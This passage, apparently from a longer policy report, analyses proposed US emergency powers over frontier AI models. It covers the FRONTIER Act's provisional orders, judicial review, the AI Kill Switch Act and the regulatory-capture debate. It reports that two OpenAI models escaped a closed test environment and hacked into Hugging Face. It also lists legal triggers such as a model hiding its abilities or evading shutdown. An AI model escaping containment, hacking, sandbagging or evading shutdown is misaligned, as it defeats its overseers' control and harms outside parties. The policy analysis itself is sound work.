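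| Day | What would happen under the bill |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for Commerce's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
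| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

The order must state the restrictions, the preliminary reasons for them and the conditions for lifting them. It can also be narrow, covering only certain users or purposes. In June, Commerce could have used such a power to block help with hacking without restricting the Lisbon firm's translators.

Despite the time limits, Commerce could keep a model off the market for 130 days before needing a renewal. If open-weight rivals lag by four months, an unjustified order could last for the model's entire lead over them. Commerce would also have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so a provisional order that lapsed might never become public.

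Officials can also renew temporary powers out of habit. Congress let its main export-control statute lapse in 2001, and presidents kept the rules in force by renewing a national emergency every year until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring a new written finding for each 90-day renewal, but the same Secretary makes every finding.

*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the whole system end after nine years unless Congress renews it. Until then, the safety standards could become stricter but never looser, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). That would protect them from lobbying, but it would also leave a mistaken standard in place until Congress acted.

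### Prompt review by a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, all challenges would go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. A challenged order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. Before a final order was issued, a court could hear only constitutional claims. The June shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it.

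The bill also leaves it to the developer to sue, whereas the film-censorship ruling in *Freedman v. Maryland* required the government to go to court. But at the hearing inside Commerce, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it was adequate.

A right to sue also helps only if someone uses it in time. Anthropic negotiated in June and never went to court, and the bill gives customers no right to a hearing. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, whatever law the government relies on, and suggests that Congress should be able to override restrictions. An override would help against a president who abused the power but would rarely come quickly.

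A further safeguard in the FRONTIER Act lets federal officials restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act itself. An export-control letter that relied on such a risk would be unenforceable. Commerce could try to avoid this safeguard by giving another reason, such as possible use by foreign military intelligence, which was one of the grounds it cited in June.

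### Proposals before lawmakers in late 2026

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as mainly a transparency bill, with "a big stick attached". The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors.

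The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies build the technical means to slow or shut down their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were due to introduce it two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

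| | FRONTIER Act's emergency power | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the intelligence director and the Commerce Secretary |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Generally those that took at least $100 million of computing, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI |
| Possible triggers | Imminent risk of catastrophe | A model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
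| Maximum fine | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

Concrete triggers leave officials less room for favouritism than a judgement about imminent risk does. But a threshold for deaths or damage is met only after the harm has happened, so the Kill Switch Act's other triggers would have to provide early warning.

Amodei proposed a broader law on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei also suggested the government should be able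 to block training or releases, but that he opposes a general pause. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators about as long as the June order allowed for designing the framework and reviewing a model. But if American developers lost three months in each generation while Chinese developers carried on, China's four-month lag could shrink towards one month. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn partly from American models. Amodei would address this by restraining China in other ways, including through three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter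 laws in most areas, while the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such audits would make a quick decision easier to defend, since officials would already have evidence when a danger appeared.

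### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies want to secure their position and keep out competitors. Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated these rules (*It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, 2026).

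Critics who favour regulation also distrust the people writing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

The charge is stronger against some provisions than others. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI, so it would not burden a start-up much. A compulsory wait is more suspect, because it would also stop a company in second place from using a strong new model to overtake the leader. The tests may matter most, because the leading developers know more about their models than officials do, and officials would have little time in an emergency to get a second opinion.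 The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, but each of the largest developers would still hire its own.
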